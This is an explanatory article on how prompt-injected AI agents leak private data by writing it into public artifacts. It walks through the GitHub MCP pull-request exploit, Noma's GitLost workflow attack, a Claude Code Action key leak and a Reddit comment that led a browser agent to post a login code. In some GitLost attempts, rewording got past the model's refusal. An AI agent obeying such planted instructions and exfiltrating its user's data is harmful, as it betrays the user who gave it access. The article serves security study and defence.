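# How hijacked AI agents leak data by writing it where an attacker can read it

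## How an agent's own writing can carry data out

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. An agent can search a mailbox, update a customer record, answer a support ticket or comment on a piece of code, and many users connect a single agent to several such services. Some of an agent's tools write text where other people can read it. An attacker who gets an agent to follow malicious instructions can have it copy private data into one of those places and then read the data there. Since 2025, researchers have documented such leaks through public code repositories, support desks, shared pages, email and calendar invitations.

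### Agents, connectors and write tools

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a search tool and the words to search for. The software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then makes another request or stops and answers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an LLM (large language model) agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

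A connector is software that gives an agent access to a service such as GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, or Notion, where teams keep shared pages. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard created by the AI company Anthropic. The MCP home page compares it to a USB-C port, which fits many devices. MCP has spread quickly, and in the 28 July release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building on it.

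A connector usually has the same permissions as the person who installed it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, users' permissions mirror their access on the external service. So an agent working for an engineer can read the private code the engineer can read and post wherever the engineer can post.

A read tool only retrieves content. A write tool creates, changes or sends content, and what it produces (a comment, a page, a ticket, an email, a calendar event) is an artifact. MCP lets a connector's developer attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside systems. In a March post about the hints, the maintainers explain that software using a tool without hints should assume the worst on all four counts, and that it should not rely on hints from a connector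 it has no reason to trust (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Even accurate hints don't show who will be able to read what the tool writes. They are also the same for every call, so a tool for posting comments has the same hints whether the comment goes to a private repository or a public one.

### Planted instructions

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker without access to the AI system plants instructions in content that the system will later process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model follows the hidden line as an instruction.

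Outsiders can plant such text in many places, including the material people most want an agent to read for them. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the American non-profit's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists email, shared document systems and ticketing systems, as well as images, screenshots and invoices.

Older software had a similar weakness, which programmers have largely fixed. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. David C argues that language models have no such separation. The operator's rules, the user's request and the text of a stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence.

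Developers tag the parts of the text a model reads, with one tag for the user's words and another for tool output, and train models to give tool output no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how closely models' internal activity follows these tags. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They were then applied to text that read like a user's message but was tagged as tool output. On several models, the classifiers gave this text less than a 20% chance of being tool output and assigned most of the remaining probability to "user". This showed that the models had relied on the style of the text and largely disregarded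 its tag. This confusion also predicted how often attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Training still helps. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks the company knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. Those that succeed tend to resemble the tricks fraudsters play on office staff. OpenAI's example, which outside researchers reported in 2025, was an email that looked like routine follow-up on a company restructuring. It asked the assistant to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and submit them to an outside system. In testing, it worked half the time with one user request. OpenAI adds that filters for malicious text usually miss attacks of this quality, because spotting them is about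 as hard as spotting a lie.

David C concludes that designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. An agent is hijacked when it follows planted instructions instead of its user's. If nobody can rule that out, safety depends on what the agent's tools let it do.

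### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker plants instructions in the untrusted content to make the agent send out the private data. An agent that lacks any one of the three capabilities may still misbehave, but it cannot send its user's private data to an attacker.

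Willison advises avoiding the combination. He distrusts products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways and needs to succeed only once. But avoiding the combination is hard when users assemble their agents from parts. As the Model Context Protocol maintainers point out, people routinely combine tools from several connectors, so the risk depends on all the tools in a session. A tool that searches email may be harmless until the user adds a second connector that can post to the web.

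A single connector can also supply all three capabilities. Willison's example is the GitHub connector, which in 2025 could read issues filed by strangers, read private code and open pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to code, and anyone can view it if the repository is public.

A write tool gives an agent the third capability in the trifecta, "communicating out", whenever an outsider can read what the tool writes. The agent can leak data this way without ever contacting the attacker. This is easy to overlook because "communicating out" suggests a connection to an unfamiliar machine, and a security team may believe it has closed the channel once it has blocked such connections.

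### Fetching and writing

Most of the well-known leaks from AI assistants have worked by getting the assistant to fetch a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an address can carry extra information at its end, and that the server receiving the request normally logs the full address. If planted instructions get a model to load an address on the attacker's server with, say, a document title attached, the attacker can read the title in the logs. The request may be only for an embedded image, so the user may see nothing unusual.

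*EchoLeak* (2025) analyses such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and documents. The instructions arrived in an email from outside the company. When an employee later asked Copilot about an internal matter, the answer included an image whose address contained company data, and the chat window loaded the image without anyone clicking. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, fixed it, and reported no known use of it against customers. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email led ChatGPT's research agent to search a Gmail inbox and visit a web address that contained what it found. The request came from the provider's servers, where the victim's company had no monitoring.

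An agent can leak data through the address of a page it fetches. OpenAI lets its agents load a page automatically only if an independent web crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain secrets from it. For any other address, the agent has to try a different page or the user gets a warning. OpenAI limits the guarantee to data that leaks through the address itself.

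Exfiltration by writing avoids this check. The agent puts the private data in the body of a comment, page or message and sends it to a service the user has connected, such as GitHub or Notion. To a firewall, the request looks like normal traffic. The attacker also doesn't need a server to receive the data, whereas a fetching attack does, even though it can sometimes hide behind a trusted site that forwards the request. The artifact stays where the agent put it until somebody removes it, so the attacker can collect the data hours or weeks later by viewing a public page or logging in to an account. The victim can often see the artifact too, and may soon notice a pull request full of salary data, but deleting it does not help if the attacker has already made a copy.

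MITRE's *ATLAS* catalogue lists this technique as *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0086). In MITRE's definition, an adversary invokes tools "capable of performing write operations" and encodes sensitive information in their inputs, within an action that looks legitimate. The entry lists sending emails, creating or modifying documents, updating customer records and generating images or videos as variants. The tool may be a legitimate one misused through prompt injection, or it may be malicious from the start. MITRE added the entry on 30 September 2025 and last revised it in May 2026. It grades the technique "Realized", and grades the neighbouring entries on discovering an agent's configuration and collecting data through its tools "Demonstrated".

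An attacker only has to be able to read the place where the agent writes the data, which can be a public repository that the victim owns and controls. The definition's "adversary-controlled location", such as an inbox, a document or a server, is therefore too narrow for many of the cases.

Chat programs can combine the two routes, because the agent writes a message and the app then fetches a link in it. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that apps such as Slack and Telegram request linked pages to generate previews. If a hijacked agent posts a link with private data attached to the address, the app requests that address at once and the data leaks. This happens regardless of who is in the chat, so even a private conversation between one user and the agent can leak data.

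### Who can read the result

In every other case of writing, data leaks when an agent copies it to a place with readers the original did not have. The reader set of a piece of data, or of an artifact, is everyone who can read it. Destinations fall into four groups based on their reader sets.

| Who can read the artifact | Typical artifact | How the attacker gets to it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Comment or pull request in a public repository | Opens the page |
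| The person who planted the injection | Reply in a support ticket | Reads the ticket they opened |
| Whoever the tool call names | Email, direct message, calendar invitation | Puts their own address in the planted text |
| Whoever has access to the workspace | Page in a team wiki, file in a shared folder | Uses a member or guest account, or waits until someone shares the page more widely |

The groups differ in how much a defender can learn from the tool call alone. An email call contains the recipient's address, so a program can check it against a list of approved contacts before the email is sent. A call that creates a wiki page may contain only a title, some text and the name of a parent page. The parent page's settings determine who can read the new page. The agent may never have checked those settings, and an administrator can change them later. A reply to a support ticket looks proper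 because the tool is meant for answering the person who wrote in. Whether a comment on a repository is public depends on the repository's settings, which the comment's text doesn't show.

OpenAI's guidance to its business customers rates write actions by who can see the result as well as by whether the app is trusted. *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data, which limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off several features that make outside requests. In company workspaces it does not switch off every connected app, so administrators must choose which ones to allow. OpenAI rates write actions as high risk, even in a trusted app, if the result is widely visible or it is unclear who can see it. It rates them as medium risk if visibility is limited, and advises administrators to enable them only when they are confident that nobody but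 trusted people can see the result. Administrators therefore have to find out who can see what an app writes. Read actions are rated as less likely to send data out, though they can still supply the data that an attacker wants.

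## The 2025 GitHub connector exploit

In May 2025, two researchers at the Swiss security company Invariant Labs showed that a stranger with no access to a victim's GitHub account could get the victim's AI agent to copy private data into a public repository. The agent used GitHub's official connector, the GitHub MCP server. Programmers then argued over whether the connector, the model or the user's settings were at fault. GitHub has changed the connector several times since.

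### The demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited*, which Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner published on 26 May 2025, describes an attack on one account's demo repositories. One was public and held a simple Pacman game. The others were private and held personal projects and information about the account's owner. The owner used Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat app for computers. The connector acted with the owner's permissions, so the agent could read the private repositories as well as the public one.

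Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, which is a bug report or request, in a public repository. The attacker filed one in the Pacman repository, praising the project and suggesting that its author get more recognition. The attacker asked for someone to read the README files (the pages that introduce each project) in all the author's repositories, then add a section about the author to the Pacman README that listed everything else the author was working on.

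Nothing happened until the owner asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent then took three steps:

1. It went through the open issues and read the attacker's text.
2. It read the private repositories, which added their contents to the model's input.
3. It wrote the new README section and opened a pull request with it in the public repository.

The pull request contained the owner's salary, their plan to move to South America, and the names of private projects, including one called Jupiter Star. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that this text did not go straight into the README. But the pull request was public, so the data leaked as soon as the agent opened it.

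Two further details came out on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where Beurer-Kellner answered questions. The owner's actual prompt told the agent to address the issues as well as look at them, which gave it a reason to propose changes but not to open private repositories. One commenter argued that the planted text could have supplied the instruction to act, but the test doesn't show whether a request only to read the issues would have led to a pull request. The issue on display also differed slightly from the one the agent had read, because someone had mistakenly edited it after the run and removed an instruction to leave out one of the owner's other repositories.

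By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner write that many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching what the agent does. With that setting, one harmless request is enough to set off the whole sequence. They give no figure for how many users do this, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports the claim as something the researchers suspect.

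### A confused deputy

GitHub's access controls worked correctly throughout the attack. The owner had permission for everything the agent did.

| What the agent did | Why GitHub allowed it | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issues in the public repository | Anyone can read them | The owner |
| Read the private repositories | The owner can read them | The attacker |
| Opened a pull request in the public repository | The owner can propose changes there | The attacker, after the owner had told the agent to address the issues |

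The attacker could have read the issues and opened a pull request from their own account. They lacked only permission to read the private repositories, so they used the agent to read them.

This makes the agent a confused deputy, as David C warned. Ordinary programs can be confused deputies too. Suppose a printing program on a shared computer also records what each person owes, so it has permission to write to the accounts file. A user without that permission asks the program to save a document under the accounts file's name, and the program overwrites the accounts. The computer checked that the program had permission to write to the file, but not whose request it was carrying out.

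The agent used the owner's authority to carry out the attacker's request. PolicyLayer's *GitHub MCP Prompt Injection* calls the attack a classic confused deputy and adds that the connector gave the agent the owner's full credentials, so it could access both private and public repositories in the same context.

One Hacker News commenter proposed giving the agent only the permissions of the person who wrote the request. This would have stopped the attack, because the stranger who filed the issue had no right to see anything private. Another commenter suggested the common remedy of letting a program do only what its user is allowed to do, which would not have helped because the owner was allowed to read the private repositories.

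However, it is hard to put into practice. GitHub received a tool call and the owner's access token, a password-like string that identifies an account and sets what its holder may do. Neither showed that a stranger's text had prompted the call. The model could not reliably supply this information either, because it had received the owner's request and the stranger's issue as one sequence of text.

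### Whether GitHub could have fixed it

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner describe the weakness as architectural and argue that GitHub alone cannot remove it by changing the server. They say the fix has to come from the agent system, the software that runs the model and its tools. Invariant Labs had a commercial interest in this conclusion because it was promoting products that monitor and restrict agents at that level, but the argument should still be judged on its premises.

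**The connector had no bug in its code.** Earlier attacks on MCP had relied on malicious tools, but here every tool was genuine and worked as described. The researchers, heise online and DevClass all agree on this. Software that works as designed can still be unsafe, and some commenters on Hacker News thought the connector should never have allowed an agent to mix private and public repositories.

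The claim that the weakness affects every model and every app is sound if it means that any agent using the connector in this way will read text from strangers. Whether the agent then follows that text depends on the model. The researchers tested one model in one app, and their post shows one successful attack. That is enough to show that a model with extensive safety training could follow a simple injected request, but not how often this happens or how other models compare. The researchers also write that many commercial detectors of prompt injection miss the attack, but they don't name the detectors or give numbers.

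**The connector cannot detect that a pull request contains private data.** An agent reads a private file in one call and opens a pull request in another, and the model can reword the data in between. A commenter on Hacker News asked how the connector could determine that two such calls were related.

The connector may not need to check what the text contains. Each call the agent makes through it names a repository, and GitHub can look up whether that repository is public. The connector could therefore refuse to write to public repositories once the agent has read a private one. Invariant Labs' suggested rule, which limits an agent to one repository per session, also relies on the repository named in each call. Another commenter suggested that the connector ask the user before every write to a public repository. Refusing the write or asking the user could have stopped this attack, though refusing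 would also block legitimate work, such as using notes from a private repository to answer a question in a public one.

The premise is stronger when an agent uses several connectors. If the salary had come from a mailbox, GitHub's connector would have received only an ordinary pull request, with no earlier private read to suggest a leak. In July, GitHub (2026) announced that its server supported the new version of MCP, which removes sessions, the protocol's way of grouping a client's calls. This makes it harder for a server to link a private read to a later public write, because it now has to track them some other way. In the same announcement, GitHub said it expects more servers to support elicitation, which lets a server ask the user a question during a task. A connector could use this to ask for confirmation before a public write.

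**The connector has to show strangers' text to the agent.** Maintainers want agents to handle bug reports, many of which come from strangers. Soon after the demonstration, someone proposed an optional filter for the connector that would show agents only text from people with push access (permission to change a repository's code). DevClass called the idea interesting but crude, because it would hide many useful contributions. GitHub later built a filter of this kind.

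GitHub's server could therefore have blocked this particular attack by restricting either what the agent read or where it wrote. Each restriction would have made the connector less useful, and neither would have protected other services' data. The researchers were right that GitHub could not fully fix the problem alone. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison had no better answer at the time and could only advise users to be very careful.

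### The case against the user's settings

Many commenters on Hacker News saw no flaw in the connector. They thought the owner, having given an agent access to private repositories, should not have been surprised when it used that access. GitHub offers fine-grained access tokens that can be limited to chosen repositories. With a token for the Pacman repository alone, the agent could not have read anything private and the attack would have failed.

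Beurer-Kellner agreed that overly broad tokens were one of the causes. But he said people want general-purpose agents and don't want to grant access to each repository separately, so they give the agents broad tokens and trust the model.

Other commenters blamed GitHub for making narrow tokens so difficult to set up. One imagined a user looking at 20 or 30 separate permissions, giving up and creating a token that covers everything and never expires. Another replied that this had happened to them. A developer who tried Jules, a coding agent from Google, found that it asked for permission to do everything his account could do. To limit its access, he created a second GitHub account with access only to the repositories he wanted Jules to work on.

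GitHub's own advice supports narrower access. In the version of the connector's instructions released on 17 June, GitHub (2026) advises users to grant only the permissions they need and to use separate tokens for different projects.

Restricting a token's access only helps if the task needs little access. Suppose a company uses its public code library in a private product. If an engineer asks an agent to find out why a reported bug affects the product, the agent may need to read the private repository and comment in the public one. Even if the token gives read-only access to the private repository, the agent can still leak data by including it in a public comment.

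The other criticism concerns the skipped confirmations. Claude Desktop's default setting would have given the owner a chance to stop the attack, and an owner who read the pull request before approving it would have seen their own salary in it. Stepankin, a GitHub security researcher quoted by The Stack, takes a similar view of coding agents in general. He expects that better models may eventually need fewer confirmations, but writes that for now "we need to carefully monitor the actions performed by the model".

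DevClass doubts that people can keep checking every call. A heavy user of an agent has many calls to check, and a confirmation protects them only if they read all the details each time. The owner in the demonstration might also have approved the agent's requests to read private files, since reading one's own files looks harmless.

heise online puts some of the blame on MCP itself, which it accuses of neglecting security. Its examples are session identifiers in web addresses and poor guidance on authentication, but neither played any part in this attack. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that an agent using GitHub's command-line program would be just as exposed, without any MCP connector.

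A careful owner could have prevented this leak by giving the agent a token with narrower access and requiring confirmation for its actions. But many people will choose the more convenient settings, and some tasks need access to private and public repositories at once, which isn't safe even with better settings.

### What GitHub has changed

GitHub doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the demonstration. Arora looked for a response and reports in *Exfil through an approved tool* that there was none. The attack also has no CVE number, the identifier given to publicly catalogued software flaws. In August 2025 a user filed a report in the connector's repository that reproduced the attack, but the report went stale without an official reply. Arora, who develops a tool that records what agents do, acknowledges that the tool would not have prevented the leak.

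In August, GitHub (2025) added scanning for passwords and keys in the connector's calls to public repositories. This scanning would not catch other private data, such as a salary or a project name.

On 10 December, GitHub (2025) announced that the connector now removes hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. It strips invisible characters, unsafe HTML and parts of code blocks that don't appear on the page. This makes it harder to hide instructions from human readers. The filter would have made no difference to the Pacman issue, which was written in visible, plain English.

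The same announcement introduced lockdown mode, which users have to switch on. In this mode, the connector checks whether the author of each item in a public repository has push access. The agent gets an error if it tries to open an issue or pull request whose author lacks that access, and the connector filters out comments, reviews and sub-issues by such authors. Lockdown mode does not affect private repositories.

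Lockdown mode therefore removes only the untrusted content from the lethal trifecta. The agent can still read private repositories and write in public ones, so planted instructions that arrive by another route, such as an email connector or a collaborator's stolen account, could still cause a leak. The June 2026 instructions also omit the tool that lists a repository's issues from their list of affected tools. According to Arora, that tool gave the agent the full text of the malicious issue in the demonstration. It is therefore unclear whether lockdown mode would hide the text at that step.

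Lockdown mode is least suitable for the kind of work the owner wanted done. GitHub's documentation for automated workflows recommends it as a protection against prompt injection, but allows maintainers with other safeguards to switch it off for tasks such as sorting incoming issues, planning work based on them and detecting spam. These tasks all require the agent to read what outsiders have written.

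Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports a small test from August. The tester requested an outsider's issue from a public repository. The connector returned the full text with lockdown mode off and an error with it on. The tester then requested an issue whose author probably did have push access, and got an error again. According to both error messages, the tester's access token could not be used to look up the author's permissions. So the connector had blocked the outsider's issue because the check failed, without establishing that the author was an outsider. Blocking issues when the check fails is safe, but it makes the mode of little use to people reading repositories they don't help maintain.

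Lockdown mode has also had bugs. Aikido, a security company, reports that versions up to 1.0.2 could wrongly treat an author as having push access or a repository as private, which could let untrusted text through. GitHub fixed this in version 1.0.3. A later advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), describes a flaw in shared servers, which ran every user's lockdown checks with the credentials of whoever had connected first. GitHub fixed that in version 1.1.2.

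Users can also run the connector in read-only mode, which offers no write tools even if the user's configuration includes them. The agent then has no way to publish private data through the connector. This mode would suit an owner who only wants a summary of the open issues, but not one who wants the agent to propose fixes. In January, GitHub (2026) added a feature that hides tools a user's token does not permit, but it applies only to the older "classic" tokens. This feature would not have helped in the demonstration, because the owner's token permitted every step.

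More recent work addresses how data moves between repositories. The connector includes code for labelling tool results as public or private and for recording how far they can be trusted, according to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), which documents a version released on 18 May. The connector only defines these labels, and a separate service has to enforce them. A proposed change to GitHub's code would add the labels to the results of reading an issue, but only for users who have opted in to experimental features.

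Microsoft describes a similar division of work for agents in general. Tools label their results, the software that runs the agent carries those labels forward to later calls, and a policy engine allows or blocks each call. This supports the researchers' claim that a complete fix has to involve the agent system. It also shows that GitHub can help, because its connector can supply the facts about repositories that the rest of the system needs.

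GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a more flexible version of lockdown in Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents automatically on repositories. Maintainers choose how trustworthy content must be before an agent can see it, based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. They can make a stranger's issue, such as a useful bug report, visible to the agent by adding a label or an emoji reaction. They can also restrict the agent to named repositories.

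The system tracks data from private repositories but, according to GitHub Next, does not yet stop that data from reaching unauthorised destinations. mcp.directory's *GitLost* reports that on 6 July 2026 the company Noma Security disclosed a way to make these workflows leak private repository contents through a public issue.

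## Public comments posted by unattended agents

In the Pacman demonstration, the repository's owner started the agent and could have stopped it under Claude Desktop's default settings. Companies also run unattended agents, which start automatically after an event such as a new bug report and post their replies online before anyone at the company has read them.

### Agents that start on an event

On GitHub, these agents usually run in GitHub Actions, the site's automation service. Actions runs workflows, which are files in a repository that list jobs to run when something happens, such as someone opening an issue. Conventional workflows follow fixed steps, like running the same tests on every change. If a workflow includes an agent, the text of the issue can influence which steps the agent takes.

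GitHub's Agentic Workflows system lets maintainers write an agent's instructions in plain English and turns them into an ordinary Actions workflow. GitHub released a technical preview in February 2026 and a public preview on 11 June. In the June announcement, GitHub (2026) suggests using the system to sort issues, investigate failed tests and update documentation.

All this makes an attacker's work easier. The stranger in the Pacman case had to wait for the owner to ask about open issues, but filing an issue may be enough to start an unattended agent. The agent replies under that same issue, so the attacker knows where to look. If the model refuses, the attacker can file another issue with different wording. The attacker can also read a public repository's workflow files beforehand to learn which ways of getting data out are available (Microsoft, 2026).

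An agent that answers strangers' issues has to read untrusted text and post in public. Access to private data is therefore the only part of the lethal trifecta that its operator can remove without giving up the task. Microsoft recommends a similar rule for all AI workflows, the "Agents Rule of Two", under which no workflow should combine untrusted input, access to private data, and the ability to either change things or communicate externally.

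### The GitLost disclosure

On 6 July 2026, Noma Security, which sells security products for AI agents, disclosed an attack on Agentic Workflows that breaks this rule. Sasi Levi (2026), Noma's research lead, named it GitLost. He tested a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), Noma ran the test on its own repositories, not a customer's.

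The planted issue looked like a note from a sales executive who had just met a customer. It asked for follow-up on a harmless design change, the README in the public repository, and the README in a private one. Once the issue was assigned, the agent fetched both files and answered every point in a public comment. The private README held only a title and a short description, but mcp.directory notes that the agent could have published anything its credentials let it read.

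The model refused the request in some earlier attempts, but rewording the request got past the refusal. GitHub also runs a threat-detection job that checks a proposed comment before another job posts it. mcp.directory reports that this check was active and let the comment through. The check may have had little evidence of a leak to detect, since the comment contained no password and answered the questions in the issue.

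Accounts of the test differ on which AI was used and who assigned the issue. The workflow file that mcp.directory reproduces names Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, while Expert Insights describes the agent as GitHub Copilot. Levi writes that an automation assigned the issue, but according to mcp.directory the researchers assigned it themselves. Who assigns the issue affects how easy the attack is. Levi says an attacker only had to open an issue and wait, but when assignment triggers the workflow, the attacker also needs a maintainer or an automation to assign the issue. Levi adds that the attack also worked with other triggers.

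### Defaults and the deployer's choices

Several developers objected in comments on the test issue, which is still public. One argued that Noma had chosen to create a token for private repositories and give it to an AI, so this was not a vulnerability in GitHub. Another quoted GitHub's documentation, which advises maintainers to give a workflow access to as few repositories as possible. The table compares GitHub's documented defaults with Noma's test.

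| Part of the set-up | GitHub's default | Noma's test |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories the agent can read | The workflow's own and all public ones | A private one as well, through an extra token |
| Limit on which of the token's repositories the agent may use | None | None in the published settings |
| Comments the agent can post | None | One per run |
| Human approval before posting | Not required | None |
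| People who can start a run | Those with write access or higher | The researchers, who assigned the issue |

The critics are right that a default installation would not have leaked the file. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains that a maintainer who wants an agent to read other private repositories must supply additional credentials, such as a personal access token. Unless the maintainer also restricts the agent to certain repositories, it can use everything the token gives access to.

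The extra access can be hard to spot. According to GitHub's documentation, if a maintainer stores the token under a special name, workflows can use it without mentioning it in their files. The settings published from Noma's test mention no token, so the researchers probably used this method. A colleague reviewing those settings would have seen read-only access to a single repository and permission to post a comment.

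mcp.directory answers the critics that any demonstration has to create the conditions it demonstrates. What matters is how many real organisations have an agent with a broad token that also responds to public issues. Nobody outside GitHub can say, because GitHub has not released adoption figures, as Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports. But the combination is not far-fetched. One of the examples in GitHub's documentation is a workflow that uses an extra token to read several repositories and then posts its results as a comment. The public preview announcement quotes an engineer at Carvana, an online car dealer, who praises the system for making changes across multiple repositories. Neither example involves strangers' issues, but a maintainer could add that trigger in a line or two.

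GitHub's restriction on who can start a workflow also did not stop the attack. By default, only people with write access or higher can start one, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. The researchers had that access in their own repository, so they could start a run by assigning an issue, no matter who had written its text.

GitHub automatically applies a filter in public repositories that should hide outsiders' text from the agent. It is unclear why the agent still saw the planted issue. The researchers may have filed it from an account the repository trusted, in which case the test does not show that a stranger would have succeeded under the default filter. GitHub's documentation from January also described an automatic restriction that stopped workflows in public repositories from using a token's access to private ones. The agent read a private repository anyway, so the restriction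 either was inactive in the test or did not work.

Even if the deployer chose the token, GitHub was well placed to prevent the leak. In the Pacman case, another company's app made separate calls to GitHub's connector. In Agentic Workflows, GitHub's software starts the agent, passes along its requests to read files and posts its comment, so it can detect when a run has read a private repository and is about to write in a public one. The configuration in Noma's test controlled which repositories the agent could read and how many comments it could post, but, as mcp.directory points out, nothing in it checked whether an approved comment contained another repository's files. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner had argued that the fix must come from the agent system, which in this case GitHub supplies.

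### GitHub's response

In March, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) had already warned that a hijacked agent could hide secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. The first safeguard it described was running the agent in an isolated container behind a firewall. That does not stop a leak through a comment, because the workflow is supposed to post comments.

Noma reported GitLost to GitHub before publishing, and SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) says that GitHub knew publication was coming. GitHub did not answer questions from The Register, a technology news site. When mcp.directory published its account, GitHub had not issued a code fix and the flaw had no CVE number. Noma had proposed that the documentation warn teams about sharing keys between repositories, but The Next Web (2026) reported soon after the disclosure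 that GitHub had not added the warning. Kiteworks, which sells data-security products, writes in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* that GitHub later updated its documentation, but gives no details of the update. It also writes that Noma considers the underlying design flaw unresolved.

Within a week, on 12 July, GitHub (2026) merged code for a more substantial change, a setting called "private-to-public-flows". By then, the specification for the gateway, the software that connects the agent to its tools, already included default protections against moving data from private repositories to public places. The new setting lets maintainers turn those protections off, so a maintainer who wants an agent to move data this way now has to declare it. Maintainers can exempt particular connectors or allow all such flows, although a stricter mode rejects the blanket exemption. The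 description of the change doesn't mention GitLost, so the timing may be a coincidence.

GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October. Rojas reports that agents can now run in small virtual machines, with isolated enclaves meant to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. Agents still have read-only permissions by default, and a separate job performs their writes after the threat-detection check. Maintainers can require a person to approve the output first, but this is still optional, according to GitHub's documentation. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns that the write protections do not cover workflows that give the agent direct write permission or add custom jobs.

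These changes address the route Noma used. Noma does not appear to have repeated its test on the October release, so it is not known whether the changes close that route.

### Attempts outside research

There are no public reports of anyone using GitLost against a real organisation, but attackers have tried to hijack similar workflows. Microsoft found injection attempts in public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors. In one attempt, the attacker put the instructions in an HTML comment, which a browser doesn't display but a model reads in the raw text.

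Another attempt targeted an agent that handled new issues and could open pull requests in a copy of a major documentation project. The attacker posted an issue disguised as a feature request, which led the agent to propose a change to a web page. If a maintainer had merged the change, the page would have stolen visitors' session tokens, which keep people logged in. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test which instructions worked. The attacker wanted to plant malicious code rather than extract a private file, but gained control in the same way, through an issue that an unattended agent processed.

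These attempts led Microsoft to examine Claude Code GitHub Action, Anthropic's software for running its coding agent in workflows. In a laboratory test, planted text got the agent to read the key that the workflow used to pay for the model and output it in a slightly altered form that GitHub's secret scanner did not recognise. Microsoft lists an issue comment as one place where an attacker could then have collected the key. Anthropic hides such keys from the commands its agent runs, but the agent's file-reading tool lacked this protection. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic blocked access to the files concerned on 5 May.

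This attack did not need a broad repository token. A workflow that cannot read private repositories may still hold a key worth stealing, so limiting which repositories an agent can read does not always remove private data from the trifecta.

### A login code in a Reddit reply

Unattended agents can also leak data through public comments on sites unrelated to code. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in agent that can open pages, click and type for the user. *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, August 2025) showed how a comment on the discussion site Reddit could make the agent give away access to the user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent.

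The attacker hid instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. A user opened the page and pressed the button for a summary. The agent then took these steps without any further input:

1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied their email address.
2. It used the address to begin a new login, which made Perplexity email a one-time code to the user.
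3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
4. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the attacker's comment.

With both pieces of information, the attacker could log in as the user. One-time codes normally expire quickly, but an attacker watching the thread can use one as soon as it appears.

Unlike the agent in Noma's workflow, this one started because a person asked it to. The user was at the computer, but the software did not ask them to approve anything after the first click. They had asked for a summary, which does not require writing anything on a site. An operator of Agentic Workflows has to enable comments before an agent can post them, but a browser agent can write on any site where the user is logged in, because it uses the same buttons and text boxes as the user.

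Browsers' same-origin policy stops one website's code from reading another site's pages, but it offered no protection here because the agent moved between Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail with the user's own access. Chaikin and Sahib recommend that browsers check an agent's planned actions against what the user asked for, and that they always ask the user before a sensitive step such as sending an email. They also want agents to run separately from ordinary browsing, so that an agent summarising a Reddit thread has no access to the user's mailbox.

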